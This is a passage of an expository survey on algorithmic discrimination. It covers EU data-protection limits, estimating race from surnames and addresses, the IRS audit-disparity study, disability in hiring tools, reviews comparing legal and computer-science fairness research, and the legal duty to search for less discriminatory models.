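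Explicit consent is one exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, but job applicants may not feel free to refuse, so their consent may be invalid. Another lets national legislatures permit processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU, allows organisations to process some sensitive data to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about particular individuals. In *Using Sensitive Data to Prevent Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the EU's GDPR often prevents organisations from using such data to check an AI system for discrimination.

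Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems, including recruitment tools, process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also control and document access, withhold the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

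These conditions suit a developer that tests a model in its own laboratory. They fit the hiring industry less well, because the vendor is the provider but its customers deal with the applicants. An employer that only uses the tool cannot rely on Article 10(5) to record ethnicity. The duty to delete the data also makes the exception a poor basis for a permanent system of separate passing scores.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which would extend the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. It would also have relaxed the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states restored the stricter wording in a provisional agreement in May 2026.

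Permission to hold the data does not make every use of them lawful. A lower passing score for women would normally be direct discrimination against men. The EU Court of Justice accepts some positive action, but in *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better-qualified ones. The company would have to persuade a court that a woman with 57 is as well qualified as a man with 60, as the computer scientist wanted to argue.

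### Estimating race from names and addresses

US federal rules generally bar lenders from asking credit applicants about their race, except for mortgages, where lenders must collect it. Yet the same law forbids lenders to discriminate by race. Regulators and researchers estimate race when the data are missing, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

BISG needs a surname and an address. Census tables show what share of the people with each surname belong to each racial or ethnic group, and how each group is spread across the country. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula that combines the two:

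P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product for every race

Suppose, for simplicity, that everybody is either black or white, and that 40% of people with a certain surname are black. One person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 3 of every 100,000 black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 for black and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability that this person is black is 1.2/1.8, or 67%. This is higher than the 40% based on surname alone because black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in that area. If the area were home to 0.2 of every 100,000 black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 white Americans, the estimate would be about 6%.

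The method has several known weaknesses.

- It assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. Relatives who share a surname often live near one another, so this is rarely quite true.
- The census tables leave out rare surnames. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), they list only names that at least 100 people hold, and many minority surnames fall below that number.
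- A person's estimated race can be wrong in ways related to the outcome. Black people in mostly white, wealthy areas are more likely to look white to the formula, and they may also get better loan terms than other black borrowers.

An analyst who treats each person's most likely race as their true race can underestimate a disparity. Suppose a lender rejects 40% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants. If 20% of the people labelled black are in fact white, the rejection rate for that label is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%. If 5% of those labelled white are in fact black, the rate for that label is 21%. The measured gap is then 15 percentage points, although the true gap is 20.

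Xin and colleagues prove a general version of this mixing effect and show that it persists even when the labels are highly accurate overall. They also compare estimated race with self-reported race in North Carolina voter records linked to car insurance premiums. In these data, the errors also varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and the estimated disparity could be too small or too large. These errors matter for regulation because draft rules on insurance testing in Colorado and guidance in New York both contemplate the use of estimated race.

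Better statistics can remove some of the error. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, found that uncorrected estimates generally understate disparities. Their correction still starts from the BISG probabilities, but it reduced the error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration among North Carolina voters. None of these methods is suitable for deciding how to treat an individual. A 67% probability that someone belongs to a racial group is useful when averaged over thousands of people, but it would be a poor basis for giving one applicant a different passing score.

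### The tax-audit study

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), is the best-known use of such estimates on a government algorithm. The eight researchers had expertise in computer science, economics and law, and some worked for the US Treasury or the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. This collaboration gave them access to confidential records that outside researchers could not have obtained. They released a first version in January 2023, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* later published the study.

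The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it for about 148 million tax returns from 2014, using a version of BISG that adds first names. They compared the estimates with records of some 780,000 audits. To avoid relying on a single uncertain figure, they calculated the disparity in audit rates in two ways. One weighted each taxpayer by the probability of being black, and the other fitted a line relating that probability to the chance of an audit. They proved that, under certain conditions, the first method underestimates the disparity and the second overestimates it. They checked these conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

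The IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. By the lower estimate, the rates were 1.24% for black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. Black claimants were more likely to be audited than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

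To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which show who underpaid tax whether or not the IRS's algorithm would have chosen them. The researchers trained models on the audits of claimants and simulated different ways of selecting the same overall share of claimants for audit, about 1.45%.

| Basis for selecting claimants | Audit rate, black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
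|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The disparity therefore depended largely on what the IRS wanted its algorithm to find. Wrongly claimed credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the legal tests, an error that was more common on black taxpayers' returns. The people with the largest underpayments had hidden business income and were disproportionately not black. Poor data probably contributed too, because birth records for children claimed by black taxpayers more often lacked the father's details.

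Elzayn and colleagues recommended that policymakers shift audits at least partly towards total underpayment. That would cost more per audit, because auditing a return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants' returns. They calculated that the additional tax detected would more than cover the difference, but the IRS might have to carry out fewer audits in the short term. The IRS would not need to know anyone's race to select returns this way, since the researchers needed race only to discover the problem and compare solutions. Tax Notes' *Werfel, Wyden Discuss Fixing Racial Disparities in Audit Rates* (2023) reported that the IRS commissioner said in May 2023 that the agency did not and would not consider race in selecting audits. The agency could act on the study without changing that position.

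In September 2023, the IRS confirmed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that internal work had validated the study's general findings. The agency promised far fewer audits focused on credits and changed how its scoring used information about where children live. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the main division responsible had started 53% fewer audits of claims for this credit than the year before. It had also introduced a new scoring model and developed two pilots, one based on the study's idea of pursuing business income.

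Reducing audits does not necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS had cut the rates in the first row of the table by 53% for everyone, they would have fallen to about 1.41% and 0.49%, and black claimants would still have been nearly three times as likely to be audited. TIGTA criticised the agency for having no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, and no results were available yet.

The work then lost support within the government. According to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025), the Trump administration put the Treasury's equity team on leave in January 2025, which probably stalled efforts to correct the bias. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, had planned to study whether its help reached all demographic groups equally, but its *Determine Whether TAS Case Receipts and Outcomes Are Consistent*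 records that its leaders decided not to go ahead.

Asking people their race would avoid the errors of estimating it. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) recommended asking. But Daniel Ho, a professor of law and political science who co-wrote the study, told Bloomberg Government that response rates had fallen sharply at some agencies that made the question voluntary. If the people who decline differ from those who respond, the new data will be biased too.

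### Disability

The dispute over race and sex is mostly about whether a company may know which group an applicant belongs to, but two legal and technical analyses conclude that knowing the group may not help much with disability. Reuben Binns and Reuben Kirkham argue in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People with Disabilities?* (2021) that disability needs a fundamentally different approach from other protected characteristics because the law treats it differently. Maarten Buyl and colleagues apply the same view to recruitment software in *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* (2022).

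Disabilities differ widely in how they affect the data a model uses. A timed test may disadvantage someone with dyslexia, a video interview someone with a speech impairment, and an inaccessible web form someone who is blind. Suppose 20 of the 300 applicants in the hiring example are disabled and the tool shortlists nine of them. That is 45%, the same rate as for all applicants, so statistical parity holds. But suppose five of the 20 use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud, and the tool shortlists none of them. It then shortlists 60% of the other 15, and the combined rate of 45% hides the exclusion of screen-reader users.

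Dividing the group more finely leaves too few people for statistical analysis. If each of the five had an independent 45% chance of being shortlisted, all five would miss the shortlist about one time in twenty, so the result is suspicious but far from conclusive. A company could divide people further, by the severity of their condition or the equipment they use, until each group contained one person.

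The law deals with this by looking at the individual. The Americans with Disabilities Act and EU Directive 2000/78/EC require employers to make reasonable accommodations, such as more time or another way of taking a test, unless these would be too burdensome. An applicant who cannot complete the web form may have a claim even if all groups are selected at the same rate. A mitigation method that raised all disabled applicants' scores by five points would not help someone whose application never reached the model, and it would give points to others whom the test had not disadvantaged.

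The objection to separate treatment is also weaker for disability. The Act does not let Americans who are not disabled sue an employer for treating a disabled person better. The man who scored 57 could complain about a lower passing score for women, but he could not use the Act to complain about extra time for a disabled applicant.

Data on disability is especially difficult to collect. American employers generally may not ask about disability before making a job offer, although they may ask whether an applicant needs an accommodation for the hiring process. In the EU, the answer to a question about disability would usually count as health data under the GDPR. Many people also prefer not to disclose a disability to a prospective employer. A company can still find many of the barriers in its hiring tool without a database of disabled applicants by having disabled people try the tool before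 it goes into use. It can also offer every applicant another way to apply.

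## Which topics each community studies and which it neglects

Research on disability is rare in both fields. Of the 1,570 papers on algorithmic fairness that Lenders and Oloo collected, only eight focused on disabled people. Their study is a scoping review, which systematically maps what a literature covers without judging how strong each finding is. It is the main direct comparison of the topics that computer scientists and legal scholars choose. Legal scholars were more specific about where people use an algorithm and whom it disadvantages, while computer scientists were more specific about the technology.

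### The design of the main comparison

Lenders and Oloo searched Web of Science, HeinOnline, and the proceedings of the FAccT and AIES conferences. In Web of Science, they searched titles and abstracts for a word such as "fair", "discrimination" or "justice" within five words of a term such as "algorithm", "machine learning", "AI" or "classifier", and kept only papers indexed under law or computer science. They adapted the query for the other sources and found 6,027 records in all. They reduced these to 1,570 by checking titles and, where a title was unclear, the abstract. They excluded papers that were not in English or had no abstract.

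They then labelled each paper by domain (an area of life such as health or employment), demographic group and technology. A paper received a domain or group label only if it focused specifically on that domain or group. For example, a computer science paper that tests a new mitigation method on the COMPAS records and compares black with white defendants would receive neither label, because it uses the records only as a benchmark. An article on whether the shortlisting tool breaks Title VII by disadvantaging women would be labelled under both employment and gender. The rule is sensible, since a benchmark test reveals little about sentencing, but it means that the review counts only the domains and groups that papers focus on, not all those they touch on.

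Classifying authors as lawyers or computer scientists was harder. The reviewers took most authors' expertise from Scopus, a database of academic publications, and looked up others on sites such as Google Scholar and LinkedIn. Many computer scientists listed law as an area of expertise only because fairness has legal implications. The reviewers therefore compared papers by the first author's expertise and concentrated on authors from only one of the two fields. This makes the contrast clearer, but it leaves out people actually trained in both fields and provides little information about co-authorship.

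| | Earlier share of papers | Share in 2023 | Difference between the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a domain | 12% (2016) | 28% | Legal authors much more likely |
| Focus on a demographic group | 2–6% (2017–2019) | About 10% | Legal authors more likely |
| Focus on classification | About 64% (2018) | 46% | Legal authors write almost only about classification or "AI" in general |

Classification means sorting cases into categories, as the shortlisting tool sorts applicants. The figures stop in 2023. *Algorithmic Fairness over the Years* (Oloo and Lenders, 2025), a five-page workshop paper, reports partial results on demographic groups and places, but it uses the same 1,570 papers, so it does not update the comparison.

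### Domains

Even in 2023, nearly three-quarters of the papers did not focus on a particular domain. Most of the rest covered health, criminal justice, employment or the courts. Interest tended to follow scandals. Papers on criminal risk assessment multiplied after ProPublica's COMPAS investigation, as did papers on employment after news reports in 2018 about Amazon's abandoned résumé filter. Other domains received little attention, with Lenders and Oloo counting 12 papers on policing, six on advertising and three on insurance.

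Legal scholars have a reason to focus on one domain, because American law has separate statutes for employment, housing and credit. The review cites a 2018 article by Hertza on credit reporting. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which dates from the 1970s, lets consumers see the loan history that lenders traditionally relied on. It does not cover newer sources, such as social media profiles and browsing history, so a rejected borrower may be unable to check or challenge them. Hertza proposed borrowing from the EU's GDPR, which gives people access to their personal data in any industry. An article about algorithms in general would probably have missed this gap, because the gap arises from the wording of one statute.

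Computer scientists usually benefit from making a method general, because one that works on any table of data has more potential users than one designed for hiring and is easy to test on benchmark datasets. But some problems only appear in a particular domain. Résumés combine dates, free text and sometimes photographs, and a hiring system may use a different model for each. Lenders and Oloo cite an audit by Rhea and colleagues, who found that a hiring system's output could change when they submitted a résumé as a PDF instead of plain text. Tests on the Adult dataset could not reveal this problem because it contains no résumés.

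Benchmarks can also make a method look better than it is. Lenders tested this in a doctoral thesis that includes the scoping review, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024). She took students' pass or fail results on an exam and treated them as fair. She then had people predict the results under conditions that encouraged stereotypes, which produced a second set of labels that was biased against boys. Researchers normally have only biased labels, but Lenders could check each mitigation method's predictions against the fair results. Two of the four methods she tested made pass rates more equal but predicted the fair results less accurately than a model with no mitigation. By the usual standard, both would have counted as effective. The dataset has only 856 records, and the "fair" results may reflect unequal schooling, but the experiment shows that a good benchmark score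 can mislead. Lenders also notes that she had not yet tried her own methods in a real hiring or lending setting.

Criminal justice and the courts probably rank higher among the domains than they would have in a neutral search. The query accepted "justice" near "algorithm", so a paper on algorithms in the criminal justice system matched through the name of its subject, while a paper on lending had to mention fairness, discrimination or justice separately. Screening for relevance would have removed some of the excess, but probably not all of it.

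The rise from 12% to 28% could also partly reflect a growing share of papers by lawyers. Suppose that 10% of computer scientists' papers and 50% of lawyers' papers had a domain every year. If lawyers' share of all papers grew from 5% to 45%, the overall figure would rise from 12% to 28% even though neither group's rate had changed. A shift that large would be surprising, but a smaller one could account for part of the increase.

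### Demographic groups

Papers about a particular group mostly concern race or gender. More recently, papers have also covered intersectional discrimination, which affects people because of a combination of characteristics, such as being both black and a woman. The first two papers on it in the collection date from 2019, and another 18 appeared in 2022 and 2023.

Only about 7% of computer scientists' papers focused mainly on a demographic group. Lenders and Oloo write that the ratio is "14% higher" for legal experts, which could mean 14 percentage points higher (about 21%) or 14% higher in relative terms (about 8%). The first reading is more likely, because they use the figure to urge computer scientists in particular to write more about specific groups, and a difference of one point would hardly justify that.

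A likely reason for the gap is that computer science formulas work the same way for any group, while legal duties vary by group. An employer must offer reasonable accommodation to a disabled applicant but has no such general duty based on an applicant's sex. The review also cites Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who argued in 2020 that gender is not just another feature of a person. A university can compare the admission rates of men and women without asking why fewer women apply to its science departments, or how other people's expectations shaped their schooling. Answering those questions requires studying women in particular.

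Another review, *Exposing Algorithmic Discrimination and Its Consequences in Modern Society* (Dehal, Sharma and de Souza Santos, 2023), gives a very different impression of how often researchers discuss disability. From 305 search results, Dehal and colleagues selected 97 papers that reported harm from algorithmic discrimination and read them in full.

| Type of discrimination | Papers out of 97 |
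|---|---|
| Gender | 83 |
| Ethnicity | 58 |
| Age | 20 |
| Culture, including religion and politics | 16 |
| Disability | 15 |
| Sexual orientation | 7 |
| Geography | 4 |

Disability appears in 15% of these papers but is the focus of only 0.5% of the papers in the larger review. The two results are compatible because Dehal and colleagues recorded every type of discrimination a paper reported, about two per paper on average, and excluded papers that proposed a tool without discussing the problem in depth. Disability therefore seems to come up fairly often as one example among several but seldom as the main subject. The larger review may also have missed some work on disability because its search did not include terms such as "accessibility".

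Dehal and colleagues also grouped authors by whether their field develops technology or mainly uses it, as law, social science and healthcare do. Authors in the fields that develop technology covered a wide range of topics, from gaps in current research to ways of reducing bias. Those in the fields that use it wrote more directly about the damage to society and often called on technologists to repair it. This weakly supports the larger review's picture of lawyers as more interested in who is harmed, because the study combines lawyers with doctors and sociologists, does not break down the table by field, and uses four databases, two of which specialise in computing.

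### Technologies

Classification's share of the computer science papers fell from 64% to 46% between 2018 and 2023, as researchers turned to images, language and recommendation systems. The number of papers on classification still rose if the total grew by more than 39%. The search was also biased towards classification, because "classifier" was one of the words that could qualify a paper, while "ranking" and "speech recognition" were not. Lenders and Oloo acknowledge that their generic search terms may have affected the result, but they think it also reflects a real preference for classification, which other researchers had already noticed.

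New technologies raise problems that the usual fairness metrics don't address. The review describes work by Jalal and colleagues on programs that sharpen blurred photographs. Some of these programs tend to turn a blurred picture of a black person into a sharp picture of a white person. A fair hiring tool should reach the same decision whatever an applicant's race, but a fair image program has to produce a face that matches the person's race. Statistical parity doesn't measure whether it does, and the designers must first decide how to judge race from a photograph.

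Legal authors seldom wrote about such differences. Lenders and Oloo suggest that this is partly because legislators use general language so that a statute will still apply when the technology changes. Title VII, for example, regulates employment practices, whether the employer uses a paper test or a neural network. In *Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, LeRoy (2025) proposes a similarly general amendment to Title VII that would prohibit discrimination by AI. He counts it as an advantage that the amendment avoids "the technically demanding job" of tailoring a law to fast-changing systems. There is a good case for general wording. Illinois's statute on AI in hiring, for example, covers the analysis of video interviews, so it does not help a woman rejected by a résumé filter.

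A general description of an AI system can hide where the discrimination comes from. The review's example is a 2023 article by Keunen on tax authorities that automatically collect data from the internet. Keunen asked whether this is a "fishing expedition", in which officials gather information about people before they have a reason to suspect them, and treated the practice mainly as a threat to privacy. Lenders and Oloo add that younger people leave more traces online, so a fraud detector that relies on such data may flag them more often. A lawyer who knew only that the authority used "AI" would have no reason to suspect age discrimination.

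A lawsuit over housing advertisements shows that the technology can also matter to the remedy. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms disproportionately showed advertisements for homes in mostly black areas to black users and advertisements for homes in mostly white areas to white users. The users had not applied for housing, so there were no rejected applicants to count. Meta agreed to add a second algorithm that adjusts the audience until it better represents the people who should be eligible to see the advertisement. To negotiate or assess such a remedy, a lawyer has to understand how the system selects the audience for each advertisement.

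### Places

The United States was the focus of 82 papers and Europe of 60. The United Kingdom, counted separately, had 12, China had nine and India had seven. No other country had more than six. Nearly four-fifths of the 224 entries in the review's list are for the United States, Canada, Europe or individual European countries.

At least 85% of the collection named no place, even if each entry came from a different paper. Lenders and Oloo recorded a place only if the title or abstract mentioned it. An American law professor can analyse Title VII without writing "United States", and a computer scientist who uses the COMPAS records may not mention Florida. The figures therefore probably understate how American the literature is. They may also understate the amount of research from elsewhere, because the reviewers considered only papers in English and the databases may not cover regional journals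 well. In the earlier years, only about 5% of the papers had first authors at institutions in the Global South (here meaning Africa, most of Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean). That share had risen noticeably by 2023.

The lack of work on other countries matters because designers can build local assumptions into a tool and then export it. The review describes a study by Ehsan and colleagues of the algorithm that predicted British A-level grades when the pandemic prevented exams. Some schools in Bangladesh also use A-levels, but the algorithm relied on mock exams, which are not a regular part of schooling there, so pupils had to sit hastily arranged tests with little preparation. The algorithm also used each school's past results or, where there were no records of these, international averages, which were often lower than the school's real results. Comparing boys with girls in Britain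 would not have revealed these problems.

### Recidivism tools

The two fields can also cover different topics when they study the same technology. *Algorithms and Recidivism* (Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews research from law, computer science and economics on tools, such as COMPAS, that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives a total of 126 papers from 2000 to 2022, although its own counts add up to 125 (62 legal and 63 empirical).

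About 70% of the legal papers focused on concerns about the tools. In 24 papers, the concern was that the data reflected existing social biases, for example because police arrest some groups more often. In 12, it was that the tools' workings were secret or otherwise hard to understand, and in 11, that a person was judged by the records of similar people. Only eight discussed benefits, such as more consistent decisions or shorter detention before trial. Legal scholars mostly proposed changes to the surrounding institutions, including disclosure, training for judges and public participation in designing the tools.

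The empirical researchers often studied whether the tools predict better than people do. In a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, people with little experience of criminal justice saw seven facts about each defendant and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was also about as accurate. Lin and colleagues later repeated the experiment with changes and found that the tools did better than people when reoffending was less common and participants received no feedback on their answers. Scaria and colleagues warn that such experiments use ordinary people as substitutes for judges, who may decide differently. The remedies in this literature were mostly technical, such as changing the data or the way a model is trained.

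These findings suggest a division of labour, but the review's method exaggerates how neat it is. The review searched different databases with different terms for the two literatures, because a single search would have returned thousands of results from the legal databases or almost none from the scientific ones. It seems to have sorted papers largely by where they were found, so a paper by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan appears among the legal findings. The roughly equal numbers of legal and empirical papers also depend on these choices and do not measure the size of either field.

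The review is less reliable on technical matters. It states that ProPublica used predictive parity to criticise COMPAS and that Northpointe used equalised odds to defend it, which is the wrong way round. The review is more useful as a guide to legal scholars' concerns, including the conflict between fairness metrics, which six of the papers it groups under law discuss.

### Generative AI in legal writing since 2023

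Lenders and Oloo found only 13 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and expected the number to grow. In one, Venkit and colleagues had a language model write articles about people of different nationalities. Human readers found the articles on Irish people mostly harmless, but those on Tunisian people were less positive and focused more on bad news. The true number of papers was probably higher even in 2023, because the search did not include "language model" or "chatbot", and the reviewers had dropped "bias", the word language researchers commonly use for this problem.

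Legal scholars have since paid attention to generative AI, but much of their writing still treats AI as a single technology that makes decisions. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* introduces its survey of legislation by mentioning the launch of generative AI two years earlier. The survey covers 75 American bills from January 2022 to September 2024, 44 of them expressly aimed at bias. It sorts the bills by whether they prohibit a use of AI, regulate the process around it, or regulate its input data or results. These categories help in comparing laws, but they do not separate a model that scores applicants from one that writes text.

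Newer articles follow a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment* (Alcorn 2026) discusses résumé screening, video interviews, promotion and dismissal, and contrasts the "paper tests" for which disparate impact law was designed with "black-box models" in general. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026), Banks, Charles and colleagues expect discrimination through proxies for race to become more likely as developers train models on images, audio and video. But their example of how this discrimination happens is a lender's model that predicts default from where applicants live, shop and bank, which Barocas and Selbst could also have used in their 2016 article.

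This generality does little harm when an employer uses a chatbot to draw up a shortlist, which a court can assess like any other selection. It works less well when the dispute is over a piece of generated text, because there may be no decision to challenge. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) covers how to test generative systems and cites both legal work on liability and technical evaluations of chatbots and image generators.

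The legal analysis in *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) is about generative AI. It cites studies in which language models associated speakers of African American English with words such as "lazy" and "aggressive". It mainly argues that discrimination law compares a practice with a neutral baseline, but a generative model treats the majority's culture as the default, so the baseline is part of the problem. The argument is strongest for open-ended writing, where nobody can specify what a neutral answer would be. It is weaker where researchers can construct the comparison, for example by giving a model the same message in two dialects and checking whether it describes the writers differently.

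## What discrimination cases need from technical research

Someone who challenges an algorithm in court has to rely on the records the company kept and the methods researchers have already developed. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) read 15 American legal actions and identified five gaps in fairness research. Researchers have now developed a technical literature on one of these gaps, the lack of efficient ways to find a less discriminatory alternative.

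### Fifteen legal actions

The three researchers searched Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, for documents that mentioned algorithms together with discrimination or bias, and that mentioned enforcement, settlement or litigation. In May 2025 this search returned 88 results, including duplicates. They discarded cases in which "discriminate" only meant "discern", the algorithm was incidental, or nobody claimed discrimination against a protected group. Because the databases miss many trial-court and agency records, they also searched HeinOnline, Google and government websites. The final 15 cases include lawsuits, settlements, and complaints that outside groups filed with regulators.

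In a 2022 lawsuit against State Farm, homeowners alleged that the insurer's software predicted more fraud among black policyholders and so subjected their claims to greater scrutiny. In their complaint, they ask whether an equally valid way of processing claims would reduce the disparity. According to Chien, Zink and Chen, existing techniques for finding such an alternative either sacrifice accuracy to train a single "fair" model or search many models, which takes a lot of computation and may not find the best one.

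A second difficulty is that one score is often an input to another. Rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, which sells tenant-screening scores to landlords. They argued that the scores relied on credit histories, which tend to be worse for black and Hispanic applicants, and did not properly account for housing vouchers, which guarantee the landlord's rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores voucher holders. Researchers have many methods for correcting a single score, but few for tracing how a disparity in one score affects the next.

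Measuring the disparity can also be hard. New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women, and in 2021 reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination. It relied partly on regression analysis, which can test whether sex still predicts a lending decision among people with similar finances. But if the analysis controls for credit scores as a legitimate reason for a decision, it will not detect bias in the scores themselves, which was the complaint against SafeRent. In the case over Meta's housing advertisements, there were no applications to analyse. The settlement requires Meta to compare the people eligible to see an advertisement with the people who actually saw it, by sex and estimated race.

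Companies may also withhold information or fail to keep it. Mandatory disclosure can help, as it did in the 2023 case against Navy Federal Credit Union. Mortgage lenders must report data on their loans, and government researchers had used these public data to study racial disparities at credit unions. The plaintiffs could cite that research before they had seen any of Navy Federal's own records. Most academic methods assume complete data, but without public data like these, an investigator may have to reconstruct an old model from fragments of code or test a system using only its inputs and outputs.

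Finally, the company may not know who belongs to which group. In 2007, Allstate settled claims that its credit scoring led to higher premiums for minority customers. It had no record of its policyholders' race, so it could not identify prospective class members to notify them. Surname geocoding can estimate race, and the Meta settlement uses it, but a court also needs to know how uncertain any disparity calculated from those estimates is. Reporting upper and lower estimates, as the tax-audit study does, is one way to show this.

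Chien, Zink and Chen acknowledge that no search could find every case, because agencies keep separate records and many state filings never reach a database. They chose the problems they considered most important and did not count how many cases raised each one, so their study can't establish which matters most. Several cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the algorithm discriminated. They also wrongly state that *Griggs v. Duke Power* endorsed the four-fifths rule.

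### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

The search for alternatives depends on a property of machine learning that computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose five men and five women apply for loans of the same size, and three of the men and three of the women would repay. The lender can choose between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
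| Women approved | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Approved borrowers who would repay | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Correct decisions | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Both models approve one man who would default. Model A also rejects a woman who would repay, while Model B rejects a man who would repay. The lender does equally well with either model, but the gap in approval rates between men and women is 40 percentage points under Model A and zero under Model B.

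Developers can produce models with similar accuracy but different disparities by changing the features, the settings, or even the random numbers used in training. If they compare the models only on accuracy, they have no reason to notice which has the smaller disparity. When the models are more accurate, developers have less room to reduce disparity by choosing among them, because there are fewer errors to redistribute.

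### The argument for a duty to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that, because of model multiplicity, the company using an algorithm should have to search for a less discriminatory alternative. American law usually leaves that search to the plaintiff, who may lack the means to do it. The company already trains and compares many models to find an accurate one, and could record each model's disparity with little extra work.

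They propose that a company should have to show, as part of its defence, that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using the model. In their view, a model is hardly "necessary" if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. The plaintiff could still win by finding an alternative that the company had missed.

This proposal has some support in older law. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that a practice was a business necessity only if there was no acceptable alternative. In 1975, the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as a separate step for the plaintiff, and Congress adopted a version of that step in 1991, but some courts still treated alternatives as part of the employer's defence. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 also call for employers to look for alternatives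 when they validate a test.

In 2013 the US housing department left the burden of proof with plaintiffs so that neither side would have to prove a negative. A duty to search largely avoids this problem, because a company would only have to show what it had tried. But the duty is still a proposal, and Chien, Zink and Chen overstate its status when they write that legal scholars have "established" it in many contexts.

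Whether a search is reasonable would depend on the company's resources, the available tools and the size of the disparity. At a minimum, Black, Koepke and colleagues would require a company to obtain or estimate demographic data, test for disparities, search for alternatives, record why it stopped searching, and have a process for deciding when to adopt an alternative. A company could not refuse an alternative merely because it had already spent money on the original model.

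The main practical example is Upstart, a lending company that agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer black applicants than white ones. It then tried other combinations of input features and training settings, and found several models with smaller disparities. Their performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's performance, so the monitor considered them good enough. Upstart said the change would "unacceptably compromise" accuracy and declined to adopt the monitor's approach. The process took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. The case is good evidence that models with smaller disparities exist in real lending, but it also shows that the parties can still disagree about whether such a model performs well enough.

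### What counts as a less discriminatory algorithm

A court can't determine whether a plaintiff's proposed model is a viable, less discriminatory alternative to a lender's model just by testing both on the available data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain why in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* Suppose the plaintiff proposes a rule that memorises the lender's training records and approves exactly those people who repaid. The rule also approves everyone who applied after the lender began using its model. No lender could use this rule, even though it is perfectly accurate on the training records and produces no disparity among the later applicants.

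Developers normally catch rules that fit existing data but fail on new cases by testing them on data they have set aside. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff may have seen all the data while building the alternative, so none is left for an independent test. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A court would have to judge, for example, whether a complicated model that fits the old data well is likely to work on new applicants.

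The choice of data also depends on what the court is trying to do. To decide whether the company acted wrongly, Laufer and colleagues would use only the data available before it deployed the model. To choose a better model for the future, it makes sense to use the later data as well.

They also prove a limit on how accurate a model with equal selection rates can be. They measure usefulness as TPR − λ × FPR, the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate, where λ is the weight that the company gives to false positives. If group 1 has the higher base rate, the limit is

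U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the desired outcome, and BR is a group's base rate.

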